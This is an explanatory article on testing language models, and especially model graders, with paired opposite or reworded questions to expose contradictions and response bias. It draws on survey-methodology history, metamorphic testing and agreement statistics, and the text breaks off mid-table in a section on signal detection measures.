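# Cross-prompt consistency: using paired questions to test whether a language model's answers can be relied on

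## What a pair of opposite questions can show

Cross-prompt consistency is how well a language model's answers to differently worded questions about the same matter fit together. To measure it, researchers ask the model two related questions in separate conversations and compare the answers. The comparison can expose a wrong answer even when nobody knows the right one. Researchers use this method on models that grade other models' work, make forecasts, or supposedly recognise their own writing.

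In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models opposite questions about the same text, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" Two such questions form an inverted pair because their correct answers must be opposite. Before comparing the answers, a researcher recodes the second one, translating it into the terms of the first, so that "no" to "Is this response non-toxic?" counts as "toxic". The two yes/no answers can combine in four ways.

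| "Is it toxic?" | "Is it non-toxic?" | After recoding | What the pattern suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | toxic, toxic | The model judges the text toxic | Whether the text is toxic |
| no | yes | non-toxic, non-toxic | The model judges the text harmless | Whether the text is harmless |
| yes | yes | toxic, non-toxic | A pull toward "yes" | Which answer is wrong, and whether chance or a missed "non-" produced it |
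| no | no | non-toxic, toxic | A pull toward "no" | The same |

When the recoded answers to a pair disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, whatever the text contains. So a model that contradicts itself on 20 pairs out of 100 has given at least 20 wrong answers out of 200, and we can work this out without labeling any texts. The true number may be much higher, because the answers in each of the other 80 pairs are either both right or both wrong.

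A single yes/yes pair is weak evidence of what caused it. The mix of contradictions over many texts reveals slightly more. If yes/yes is much more common than no/no, that suggests the model favors "yes". A model that overlooks the "non-" in "non-toxic" would instead answer yes/yes for texts it judges toxic and no/no for texts it judges harmless.

In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot for a phishing email, and a second language model, called a model grader, judges the reply. When asked whether the reply gave concrete guidance that would help with the phishing, the grader answers yes, because the email could trick people into changing their credentials. It also answers yes when asked whether the reply avoided giving such guidance, because the email only suggests changing passwords and contains no method for capturing them. A company that asked only one of these questions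 would count the reply as a safety failure or a pass depending on which one it used.

### Recognition and response bias

An answer shows recognition when it depends on whether the text has the property in question. For example, a model that recognizes toxicity changes its answer when a harmless text replaces a toxic one. Response bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of its wording, position or role, regardless of the text. The best-known response bias is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement in the question.

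A single yes/no question about a single text cannot separate recognition from response bias, because a model that has recognized an insult and a model that answers "yes" to everything can give the same answer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) points out that the answer also combines the verdict, the answer word and that word's position in the printed list of options. If the prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", a model that favors whichever option comes first will also appear to favor the word "yes".

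Asking the same question about many texts partly solves the problem, provided the texts have already been labelled as toxic or not. A researcher can then check whether the model answers "yes" more often for the toxic ones. But a single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model leans toward "yes" or "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a test of whether models know when to call a software tool. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, earned almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. They were about equally good at telling when the tool was needed, but the Gemma model rarely called it, even where it should have, while the Phi model called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

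A model's yes-or-no answer can reflect a preference for one of the words as well as a judgement about the question. Dong and colleagues described physical situations, such as a very dry room with a humidifier, and asked whether using the tool was wise. Most models said "yes" less often than they should have. This could come from caution about tools or a preference for the word "no", and the original question alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore also used reversed wordings such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" favours using it, and recoded the replies. Of the 16 models they tested this way, four were reluctant mainly because they preferred the word "no". The other twelve were still reluctant after the researchers corrected for that preference.

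A contradiction means something different when a question has no agreed correct answer. Huang's pairs concern moral dilemmas, and the model is asked both whether it approves of a course of action and whether it opposes it. A model that says yes to both has given no clear verdict, though it has not necessarily made a factual mistake. Anyone who had asked only one of the questions would have taken the answer for the model's moral view.

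### Four imaginary respondents

Opposite questions are one way to test consistency. Another is the paraphrase pair, two differently worded questions that must have the same correct answer, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Would you describe this response as toxic?" Paraphrase pairs are easier to write, but they don't test the same thing as opposite questions, as four imaginary respondents show.

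| Respondent | Paraphrase pairs | Inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Passes all | Passes all |
| Always wrong | Passes all | Passes all |
| Always says yes | Passes all | Fails all |
| Flips a coin for each answer | Passes about half | Passes about half |

Inverted pairs are needed to detect a respondent that answers "yes" to every question, whatever the text says. Paraphrases can't detect it, because its answers always match. A researcher who used only paraphrases would rate it just as reliable as a respondent that is always right. A single inverted pair is enough to expose it, because it answers "yes" to both a question and its opposite.

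The coin-flipper can pass any one pair by luck, but its chance of passing ten in a row is 1 in 1,024, so a modest number of pairs is enough to expose it. A weighted coin falls between the coin-flipper and the yes-sayer. If it lands on "yes" four times in five, it gives the same word twice on 68% of pairs, so it passes 68% of the paraphrase pairs but only 32% of the inverted ones. No coin, however weighted, passes more than half of inverted pairs in the long run. A contradiction rate (the share of pairs whose recoded answers disagree) well above 50% is therefore worse than fair guessing and needs some systematic cause. Such rates occur in small models. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model that Hwang and colleagues tested, contradicted itself on 66% of pairs on average.

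A respondent that is always wrong, perhaps because it learned the two labels the wrong way round, passes both kinds of pair. It calls every toxic text harmless, and it reverses its answer when the question is reversed. It has recognition in the sense given above, since its answers depend perfectly on what is in the text. A respondent that calls every text toxic and words its answers accordingly also passes both kinds of pair, so a test of recognition needs some texts that have the property and some that lack it.

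Paraphrase pairs are still useful for catching a model whose verdict shifts with incidental wording, and as a control for inverted pairs. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 15% of inverted pairs. If it also gives mismatched answers on 14% of paraphrase pairs, it is probably just unstable under rewording. If it does so on only 1% of paraphrase pairs, the reversal itself is causing the contradictions.

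### Balanced questionnaires and metamorphic testing

In 1942, the psychologist Lee Cronbach observed that some people taking a true-or-false test chose "true" more often than others did, as the book chapter *Acquiescence Bias* recounts. The encyclopedia article *Response Sets*, following Cronbach's 1946 work, defines a response set as a habit or passing disposition that makes a person answer differently when the same content comes in a different form. A test can then measure the response set along with the trait. According to *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles* (1987), a report from the testing organisation ETS, one such habit is to agree when in doubt. If language models resemble people in this respect, response bias should mostly affect their answers on borderline cases.

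To offset yes-saying, questionnaire designers balanced the statements, wording half so that agreement counted toward the trait and half so that it counted against it. If a sociability questionnaire has five statements like "I enjoy large parties" and five like "I find large parties tiresome", someone who agrees with all ten scores five. That is less misleading than a score of ten, but it still makes them look moderately sociable. Detecting the habit requires comparing the two halves as well as adding them up. The psychologist Douglas Jackson made this kind of comparison with a well-known questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes. He rewrote the statements to mean the opposite and gave both versions to the same people. Agreement with one version should have gone with disagreement with the other, but the correlation was positive, and Jackson concluded that the respondents were agreeing regardless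 of content.

Software testers developed a similar method because they often lacked a "test oracle", a way of knowing what the correct output is. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so a tester can run the program in both directions, and if the two distances differ, there is a bug. The tester can also split the route at a point, run the program on each part, and check that the two distances add up to the total. Chen and colleagues called the approach metamorphic testing because each new test case is derived from an earlier one.

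An inverted pair fits this description closely. The researcher reverses the question and knows that the answer should flip, without needing to know the correct answer. The route example also shows two limits of this check. First, Chen and colleagues say only that a bug will "most likely" produce a different length on the way back. A program that made the same mistake in both directions would pass, just as the always-wrong respondent does. Second, the check assumes that every road runs both ways. On a map with one-way streets, the two distances can differ without a bug. Similarly, a pair of questions that are not truly opposite can produce a "contradiction" even when neither answer is wrong.

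The method becomes more attractive as models get better than the people checking them. For example, nobody can say with authority whether a chess engine far stronger than any grandmaster has evaluated a position correctly. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checking how a model's answers relate to each other in such cases, which they described as a form of metamorphic testing. These checks require a correct answer to exist, but nobody has to know it. If two of a model's answers cannot both be true, at least one is wrong, though the check does not show which. One violation proves that a model is inconsistent, but passing is harder to interpret because proving consistency on every input is infeasible for most properties.

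### Why the same prompt can yield different answers

Unlike the route-finding program, language models often give different outputs for the same input, which makes the results of any single pair harder to interpret.

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again. For a yes/no question, nearly all the probability may be on two tokens, with, say, 70% on "yes" and 30% on "no". If the question is asked ten times, about three of the answers will be "no". If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, those tokens are sampled too, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different conclusion.

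A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the likelier tokens, so at 0.5 the 70% for "yes" becomes about 84%. Higher values bring the probabilities closer together, so at 2 the probability of "yes" drops to about 60%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so "yes" should come out every time.

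Suppose a model has no response bias but is unsure about a text. It gives a 70% probability to "yes" when asked whether the text is toxic, and the same probability to "no" when asked whether it is non-toxic. If each question is asked once at temperature 1, the recoded answers will disagree 42% of the time, split evenly between yes/yes and no/no. Temperature 0 removes these chance contradictions, but it also hides the model's uncertainty, because a 51% probability of "yes" produces the same answer as a 99% probability. Another option is to ask each question many times at temperature 1 and compare how often the model answers "yes". Fluri and colleagues likewise note that averaging over several outputs makes a randomised model more consistent.

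Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all randomness either. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reports sending a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

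Rounding causes these differences. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. Other users' requests can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

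Variation between runs hardly matters for a long text about a physicist, but it can change a pass/fail verdict. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined open-source evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses a model grader to judge safety. The software never set the grader's temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, and verdicts on borderline items flipped between identical runs. For the worst items, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips, but one or two of the seven borderline items still received different verdicts across runs.

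Testers cannot set the temperature on some newer models. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the setting, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same of Claude Sonnet 5, where any value a user sends has no effect. If a tester asks one of these models each question once and the answers contradict each other, the model might also have given contradictory answers to the same question asked twice. The tester can find out only by repeating both questions.

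## How question pairs are built, and when they are not truly opposite

A model that answers "no" to two questions has contradicted itself only if the questions are truly opposite. "Is this essay good?" and "Is this essay bad?" are not, because "no" is the right answer to both if the essay is mediocre. Logicians call "good" and "bad" contraries, which means they cannot both be true of the same thing but can both be false. An inverted pair has to consist of contradictories, such as "good" and "not good", exactly one of which is true in every case.

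Contraries can still expose some errors. If a model says that an essay is good and also that it is bad, at least one answer is wrong, but it can answer "no" to both questions without contradicting itself. The right answers to "Does this essay have strengths?" and "Does this essay have weaknesses?" are usually both "yes", and it would be strange for both to be "no". In both examples, counting every matching pair of answers as a contradiction will overstate the model's errors.

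### Ways to make a pair

The simplest way to make a pair is to reword a question without changing its meaning, which gives a paraphrase pair. This is hard because even similar wordings can differ in meaning. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. "Is Luna the better choice?" is a stricter question than "Should I go with Luna?", because two names can both be good enough to go with, but only one can be better. On average, models answered "yes" to the "better" question 48% of the time and to the "should I" question 71% of the time. Parikh asked about both options in every decision, so a model that always picked exactly one would answer "yes" half the time. At 71%, models must have answered "yes" for both options in at least 42% of decisions.

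Whether inserting "not" produces an exact opposite depends on where the word goes. The opposite of "Is it likely that this coin will land heads?" is "Is it not likely that this coin will land heads?" "Is it likely that this coin will not land heads?" is not an exact opposite, because heads and tails are equally likely for a fair coin, so the correct answer to both this question and the original is "no".

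Swapping a word for its antonym reverses a question without using "not", but many antonyms, such as "safe" and "dangerous", leave a middle ground that "true" and "false" usually don't. Even strict antonyms can fail when the question contains a word like "all". If only one of several citations is fabricated, the correct answer to both "Are all the citations real?" and "Are all the citations fake?" is "no". *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi et al., 2026) compared several kinds of rewording and found models particularly vulnerable to antonyms. How serious that is depends partly on how strict the antonyms were.

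Researchers can also reverse a comparison, asking "Is X larger than Y?" and then "Is Y larger than X?" These aren't exact opposites, because both answers should be "no" if X and Y are the same size. The exact opposite of the first question is "Is Y at least as large as X?" Ties are rare for measurable things like the lengths of rivers, but common in matters of taste. When Parikh's prompt listed both options before asking whether one was better, the share of "yes" answers fell to 31%, so models endorsed neither option in at least 38% of cases. Parikh interprets this as declining to rank two matters of taste, which isn't really a mistake.

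Another method is to ask which statements in a list are correct and then which are incorrect. Together, the two answers should include every statement exactly once. This works only if the model has to name all the statements that qualify. If only one of four statements is correct, a request for "the incorrect one" has three right answers. Statements that are half true or disputed may belong in neither answer. The wording might also change how a respondent weighs the evidence. According to a research review in *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, people pay more attention to good features when deciding which option to choose, and to bad features when deciding which to reject.

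Finally, a researcher can swap the order of the answers, so that "Answer yes or no" becomes "Answer no or yes". The correct answer stays the same, so this is a form of paraphrase pair. With lettered options, the correct letter has to change. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) matched "Favor" and "Oppose" to A and B in both arrangements, so a model that always picks A would contradict itself. Swapping fails when an option's meaning depends on its position, as with "none of the above".

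### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Survey researchers have known since 1941 that questions that look like opposites can get inconsistent answers. Frankovic's CBS News column *Forbid Or Allow?* describes Donald Rugg's original experiment. Half the respondents heard the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard it with "forbid" in place of "allow". In the "allow" group, 75% would not allow the speeches, but in the "forbid" group only 54% would forbid them. Because the split was random, the two groups should have held similar views. If everyone had answered both questions, at least a fifth would probably have declined both to allow the speeches and to forbid them.

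Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran further experiments with the two words in the 1970s and confirmed the asymmetry, but it does not always appear. Frankovic reports that in a 1989 American survey, 19% of people said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. In the same year's survey, the wording made almost no difference for a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow.

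Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Rugg, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, argued that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute the gap to indifferent people, who endorse neither forbidding nor allowing. Their four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this. Kamoen, Van de Pol and colleagues (2018), in *I Don't Know. The Effect of Question Polarity on No-opinion Answers*, point out that "allow" is also ambiguous, because it can mean removing a barrier or not putting one up. Someone who wants the government to stay out might therefore reject both "forbid" and "allow". Holleman, in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, instead concludes that people bring similar attitudes to both questions but translate them into "yes" and "no" differently.

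The explanation affects how to interpret a model's answers to such a pair. If indifferent respondents can honestly reject both options, the pair is faulty and a no/no result is not an error. If Holleman is right, the questions measure the same thing and the mismatch is a response bias that comes from how respondents use the answer words. We can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the gap alone.

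Some published question pairs for language models are not truly opposite. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models on several survey effects and found that none matched the human pattern on every effect. They used 40 pairs to test the forbid/allow asymmetry. In one sample pair, one version asks whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, and the other asks whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. Each version combines two claims, so it is false if either claim is false. Someone who considers voting a fundamental right but would take it away from prisoners could therefore answer "no" to both.

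### Leading negations

In ordinary conversation, "Isn't it true that the shop is closed?" suggests that the speaker thinks it is closed and expects a "yes". If a researcher reads the question literally, as "Is it not true that the shop is closed?", then "yes" means that the shop is open. The same answer can have opposite meanings, so the researcher can't recode it with confidence.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. Their benchmark tests whether models can reason with words like "probably", "might" and "must". For example, it gives the premise "Savir must be at the party" and asks whether it is probable that Savir will be there. They put such questions to 29 models in five forms, each with a negated version.

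| Question | Negated version | Accuracy on the question | Accuracy on the negated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | Is it false that…? | 71.0% | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that…? | Is it incorrect that…? | 69.9% | 56.0% |
| Is it probable that…? | Is it not probable that…? | 71.4% | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that…? | Does it not follow that…? | 67.7% | 29.2% |

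The question pairs use "Is it false that…?" and similar wordings because "Is it not probable that…?" can sound like a request for agreement. A few "not" forms were kept, and two more, "Is it not correct that…?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that…?", were added to measure the difference. Accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" but 33.6% with "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy dropped from 78.5% to 17.5%.

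Such a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned badly. If "Is it not correct that…?" means "It's correct, isn't it?", the right and wrong answers swap. On that reading, Sonnet scored 82.5%, slightly better than on the unambiguous questions, and the 29.2% for "Does it not follow that…?" becomes about 70%, close to the score for "Does it follow that…?" The models may well have read these questions the way people usually do. The word "not" doesn't always have this effect, since models scored about as well on "Is it not probable that…?" as on "Is it incorrect that…?"

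Other negative forms are hard to score. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) used five phrasings to ask models to classify legal clauses. One was too ambiguous to tell how a tendency to agree would affect the answers. Another contained a double negative, so a model agreed by answering "no".

Leading questions don't always produce extra "yes" answers, so researchers can't correct for them by assuming that they do. Takayama and colleagues found that many models say "yes" more often when a question seeks agreement. But Parikh found that "Luna is the better choice, right?" got less agreement on average than "Is Luna the better choice?" The drop was statistically significant in 35 of the 106 models, and only 8 showed a significant rise. Adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?"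 raised agreement by 27 points on average. If one question in a pair is leading, the mismatch between the answers will partly measure how that model reacts to being led.

### Do reversed questions create their own errors?

Reversed items expose yes-saying and inattention, but psychometricians object that they also cause misreadings. Kamoen and colleagues summarise evidence that people take longer to process negative sentences and judge them less accurately, and that fast readers sometimes miss the "not". Others understand the sentence but answer in a way that is scored as the opposite of what they mean. Someone who agrees that the government should not admit more asylum seekers might naturally say "No, it shouldn't", and the survey would record disagreement. In these cases, mismatched answers are not evidence of a habit of agreeing. Some language models also mishandle negation, so the objection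 applies to them too.

One reply is that the harm may be small. Kamoen and colleagues tested this during the 2014 municipal elections in Utrecht, using an online tool that recommends parties based on people's political views. The tool randomly showed users positive or negative versions of 16 statements, and the analysis covered 31,112 people. They gave an opinion 94.7% of the time with either version. When the negative version used a word like "not", the rate was slightly lower than for the positive version (93.9% versus 94.2%). When it used a word like "forbid" or "abolish", the rate was slightly higher (95.9% versus 95.4%). This only partly answers the objection. Declining to give an opinion is a sign that someone found the statement confusing, but a person who overlooks a "not" isn't confused and will confidently give the wrong answer.

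A stronger reply is that response bias also shows up without negation. Hasan and colleagues included invalid inferences, for which "no" is the right answer to the ordinary question. They scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" was right and its accuracy on questions where "no" was right. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero on this measure, and guessing scores 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models beat guessing, and leaving out the negated questions raised that number only to 10. This method works only when the right answers are known.

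The objection also matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the model. A grader that misreads "non-toxic" has given a wrong verdict, just like one that favors "yes". The cause matters when a researcher wants to explain or fix the error.

### Why the questions go into separate conversations

Rugg gave each person only one of the two questions. If asked both, someone who had just refused to allow the speeches might notice the connection and adjust the second answer to fit. A researcher can get both answers from a language model without this problem by asking each question in a new conversation. If both questions are in one conversation, the model reads its first answer before giving the second, and could pass the test by reversing that answer without considering the essay or chatbot reply again.

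Earlier answers also have less predictable effects. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, November 2026) tested 22 models with pairs of questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong inserted either "yes" or "no" as the model's reply to the first question and kept everything else the same. In 21 of the models, changing that one word shifted the probability of answering "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the shift was 71 points.

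The direction of the effect also varied. In Qwen3-0.6B, an earlier "yes" always made another "yes" more likely. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, this happened in 12% of pairs under instructions to answer as a survey respondent, but in 81% under instructions to answer as a helpful assistant. Carry-over could therefore add contradictions to a test of inverted pairs or hide them. Armstrong's questions were not opposites, and the models did not write their own first answers, so the effect on inverted pairs might be larger or smaller. Asking the two questions in separate conversations avoids the problem, as long as the tester turns off any feature that gives the model access to past chats.

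### Checking a pair before use

A researcher can catch most faulty pairs before running the test.

1. Write a truth table, which lists every possible situation and the correct answer to each question. Suppose a grader has to judge whether a chatbot repaired a piece of code:

| Situation | "Did the reply fix the bug?" | "Did the reply leave the bug in place?" |
|---|---|---|
| The code had a bug and the reply fixed it | yes | no |
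| The code had a bug and the reply didn't fix it | no | yes |
| The code never had a bug | no | no |

2. Remove any case where both questions have the same correct answer. In this example, the researcher could use only code that is known to have a bug. For comparisons, they could leave out ties, change one question to "at least as large", or let the model answer "equal" or "neither".

3. Ask people who did not write the pair to look for a situation where both answers should match. A second model can do this more cheaply, but it may misread the questions in the same way as the model under test. It is safer to ask it for a specific counterexample, which a person can check, than to ask whether the questions are opposites.

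4. Try several wordings. In Hasan and colleagues' benchmark, Gemma 4 31B got nearly everything right when the questions used "valid" and "invalid", but only half right when they used "Does it follow" and "Does it not follow". In the tool-use test by Dong and colleagues, seven of the 16 models appeared reluctant under all three reversed wordings, while for five the result depended on which one the researchers used. Rewording the question without reversing it made much less difference, with at least 15 of the 16 models appearing reluctant under each of five paraphrases.

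## From pairs of answers to a measurement

A contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, while a consistent pair contains either none or two. A model's error rate is therefore at least half its contradiction rate, and any errors beyond that minimum come from consistent pairs in which both answers are wrong.

Call the contradiction rate I, and let W be the share of all pairs in which both answers are wrong. Averaged over both questions, the error rate is then:

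average error = I/2 + W

Suppose a model contradicts itself on 12 of 100 inverted pairs, and someone who labels all the texts finds that 20% of its answers, or 40 of 200, were wrong. Each contradictory pair contains one wrong answer, so these pairs account for 12 of the 40. The other 28 must be in pairs where both answers were wrong. There are 14 such pairs, so W is 14%.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Wrong answers |
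|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 74 | 0 |
| Contradictory | 12 | 12 |
| Both answers wrong | 14 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

The contradictions revealed fewer than a third of the errors. Without labels, a contradiction rate of 12% could mean an error rate anywhere from 6% (if all the consistent pairs are right) to 94% (if they are all wrong).

### Can agreement replace labels?

Researchers have long tried to estimate error rates without labels. In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) did this by measuring how often two independently trained models disagreed. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived an equation equivalent to the one above for two classifiers (programs that sort items into categories). Two wordings of a question can replace the two classifiers.

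Three classifiers are enough to work out every error rate exactly, as long as each does better than chance and their errors are independent. Two wordings put to the same model are unlikely to have independent errors, because a gap in the model's knowledge affects both answers. In the example, assuming that the two wordings have independent errors at the same rate would give an estimated error rate of 6.4% from the 12% contradiction rate, when the true error rate is 20%.

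Adding more wordings doesn't solve this. Without independence, n wordings always leave n more unknown error rates than equations. Three wordings, for example, give four equations with seven unknowns. Platanios and colleagues chose the solution in which the errors were as close to independent as possible, and their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates on two datasets. But some of their classifiers used different evidence (one judged a phrase by its spelling, another by the words around it), whereas two wordings of a question give the model the same text to judge.

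Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) later used logical constraints between categories, such as the rule that nothing can belong to two mutually exclusive ones. A violated constraint exposes an error, just as a contradictory pair does. But their method also assumes that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree, which is often true but can fail badly when the classifiers make the same mistakes.

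Another possible shortcut is to treat the contradiction rate as the error rate. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, trained the same kind of neural network twice with different random seeds. The two networks' disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice their error rate, but it was close to the error rate. This finding is about separately trained networks, though, and in the example above the shortcut would give an error rate of 12% instead of 20%.

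Finding W therefore requires labels, but not for every text. A researcher can label a random sample of the consistent pairs, and each label shows whether the pair's answers are both right or both wrong. If 7 of 44 sampled pairs are wrong, then about 14 of all 88 are. Labelling the contradictory pairs shows which question the model gets wrong more often, though it doesn't change the average error. If all 12 errors in those pairs were on the inverted question, the model would be wrong 14% of the time on the original question and 26% of the time on the inverted one.

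### Agreement by chance

Two answers can also be consistent by luck, as the coin-flipper's sometimes are. Suppose a model ignores the text and says "yes" to the original question with probability p and to the inverted question with probability q. Its answers are consistent when exactly one of them is "yes", which happens with probability:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If p and q are both 0.5, the answers are consistent half the time. If both are 0.9, they are consistent only 18% of the time. A model can also favor one verdict instead of one answer word. If it calls 90% of texts toxic under either wording, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, and its answers are consistent 82% of the time even though they don't depend on the texts.

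Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. To apply it to inverted pairs, a researcher treats the two wordings as two raters and uses the recoded answers. Here are two models that each contradict themselves on 12 pairs out of 100:

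| | Model that calls half the texts toxic | Model that calls 90% of the texts toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers "toxic" | 44 | 84 |
| Both answers "harmless" | 4​4 | 4 |
| Contradictory | 12 | 12 |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Kappa is useful here because it shows that the second model's consistency is mostly what we would expect from how often it answers "toxic". But kappa is misleading if 90% of the texts really are toxic. A good model would then call most of them toxic, and its low kappa might reflect the choice of texts more than any instability. This makes it hard to compare kappas from sets with different shares of toxic texts.

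Kappa can also hide response bias. Suppose a model is asked whether each of 100 texts is toxic and, separately, whether it is harmless. It answers "yes" to both questions for 60 texts, consistently calls 20 toxic, and consistently calls 20 harmless. It contradicts itself on 60% of pairs, which is worse than flipping a coin. Yet its kappa is 0.12, while the coin-flipper's is 0. Kappa measures agreement relative to chance, and the model's bias toward "yes" lowers the agreement expected by chance to 32%, which is below its actual agreement of 40%.

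If a model calls every text toxic under both wordings, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). It's safest to report kappa alongside the raw agreement, as Huang does for two model graders that agreed 99.3% of the time with a kappa of 0.985. Reporting the four counts (yes/yes, yes/no, no/yes and no/no) is better still, because a reader can calculate all these measures from them.

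### Separating stance from bias

The contradiction rate shows how often a model's answers conflict, but not what it would say without response bias. Huang's method estimates both the judgement and the bias by asking each question many times. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses a position when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the same position when "no" does. Then:

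stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias: b = p₊ − p₋

The stance and the bias both run from −1 to +1. Suppose a model says "yes" to "Is it toxic?" 90% of the time and "no" to "Is it non-toxic?" 30% of the time. Then p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.3, so the stance is 0.2 and the bias is 0.6. The model leans slightly toward "toxic" and strongly toward "yes". The original question alone would suggest a strong lean toward "toxic", and the inverted question alone would suggest a lean toward "non-toxic".

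It's easy to subtract the wrong numbers when measuring bias. The model says "yes" to the two questions 90% and 70% of the time, and the difference, 0.2, measures its stance. To measure its bias, a researcher has to recode the answers before subtracting.

Both measures can also be calculated from the four counts. Stance is the share of pairs with two "toxic" verdicts minus the share with two "harmless" verdicts, and bias is the share of yes/yes pairs minus the share of no/no pairs. A model that is merely unsure can contradict itself often and still have a bias of zero, because its yes/yes and no/no pairs are equally common.

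This calculation removes only biases that push the two recoded answers in opposite directions. If a model favors the verdict "toxic" however the question is worded, that preference stays in the stance. The researcher also can't use b to separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the first option without varying the order of the options.

The size of the bias also depends on the item. Suppose, for example, that a model's judgement of a text is a number, with 0 meaning undecided and higher numbers meaning more clearly toxic. An S-shaped (logistic) curve turns this number into a probability of endorsing "toxic". A pull toward "yes" adds 1.5 to the number when "yes" means toxic and subtracts 1.5 when "no" means toxic.

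| Text | Judgement | p₊ | p₋ | Stance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 0 | 82% | 18% | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Fairly toxic | 2 | 97% | 62% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Clearly toxic | 5 | 99.8% | 97% | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The pull is the same in every row, but it barely changes the answer when the text is clearly toxic. A test made up of violent threats and weather reports could therefore make a strongly biased model look unbiased. To account for this, Huang first estimates the model's judgement from ratings on numerical scales, then fits a curve like this one to its yes/no answers. The fit estimates the size of the pull and how sharply the model switches from one answer to the other. Borderline items provide most of the information about the pull, so a bias estimate near zero is weak evidence that the model is unbiased if the test has hardly any of them.

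### Sensitivity and criterion

Stance and bias are calculated without labels, so they can't show whether a model's judgements are accurate. If a researcher has labelled texts, signal detection theory can measure this. It assumes that each text gives the respondent some evidence for "toxic", and that the respondent says "toxic" when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is how far apart the toxic and harmless texts are on this evidence scale. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold is from the midpoint between them.

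Dong and colleagues give the standard formulas, which use the hit rate H (here, the share of toxic texts called toxic) and the false-alarm rate FA (the share of harmless texts called toxic):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

In these formulas z is not the stance. It is the inverse normal function, which turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Here are two respondents with the same sensitivity and opposite criteria:

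| | Lenient about saying "toxic" | Strict about saying "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 93.3% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 6.7% |
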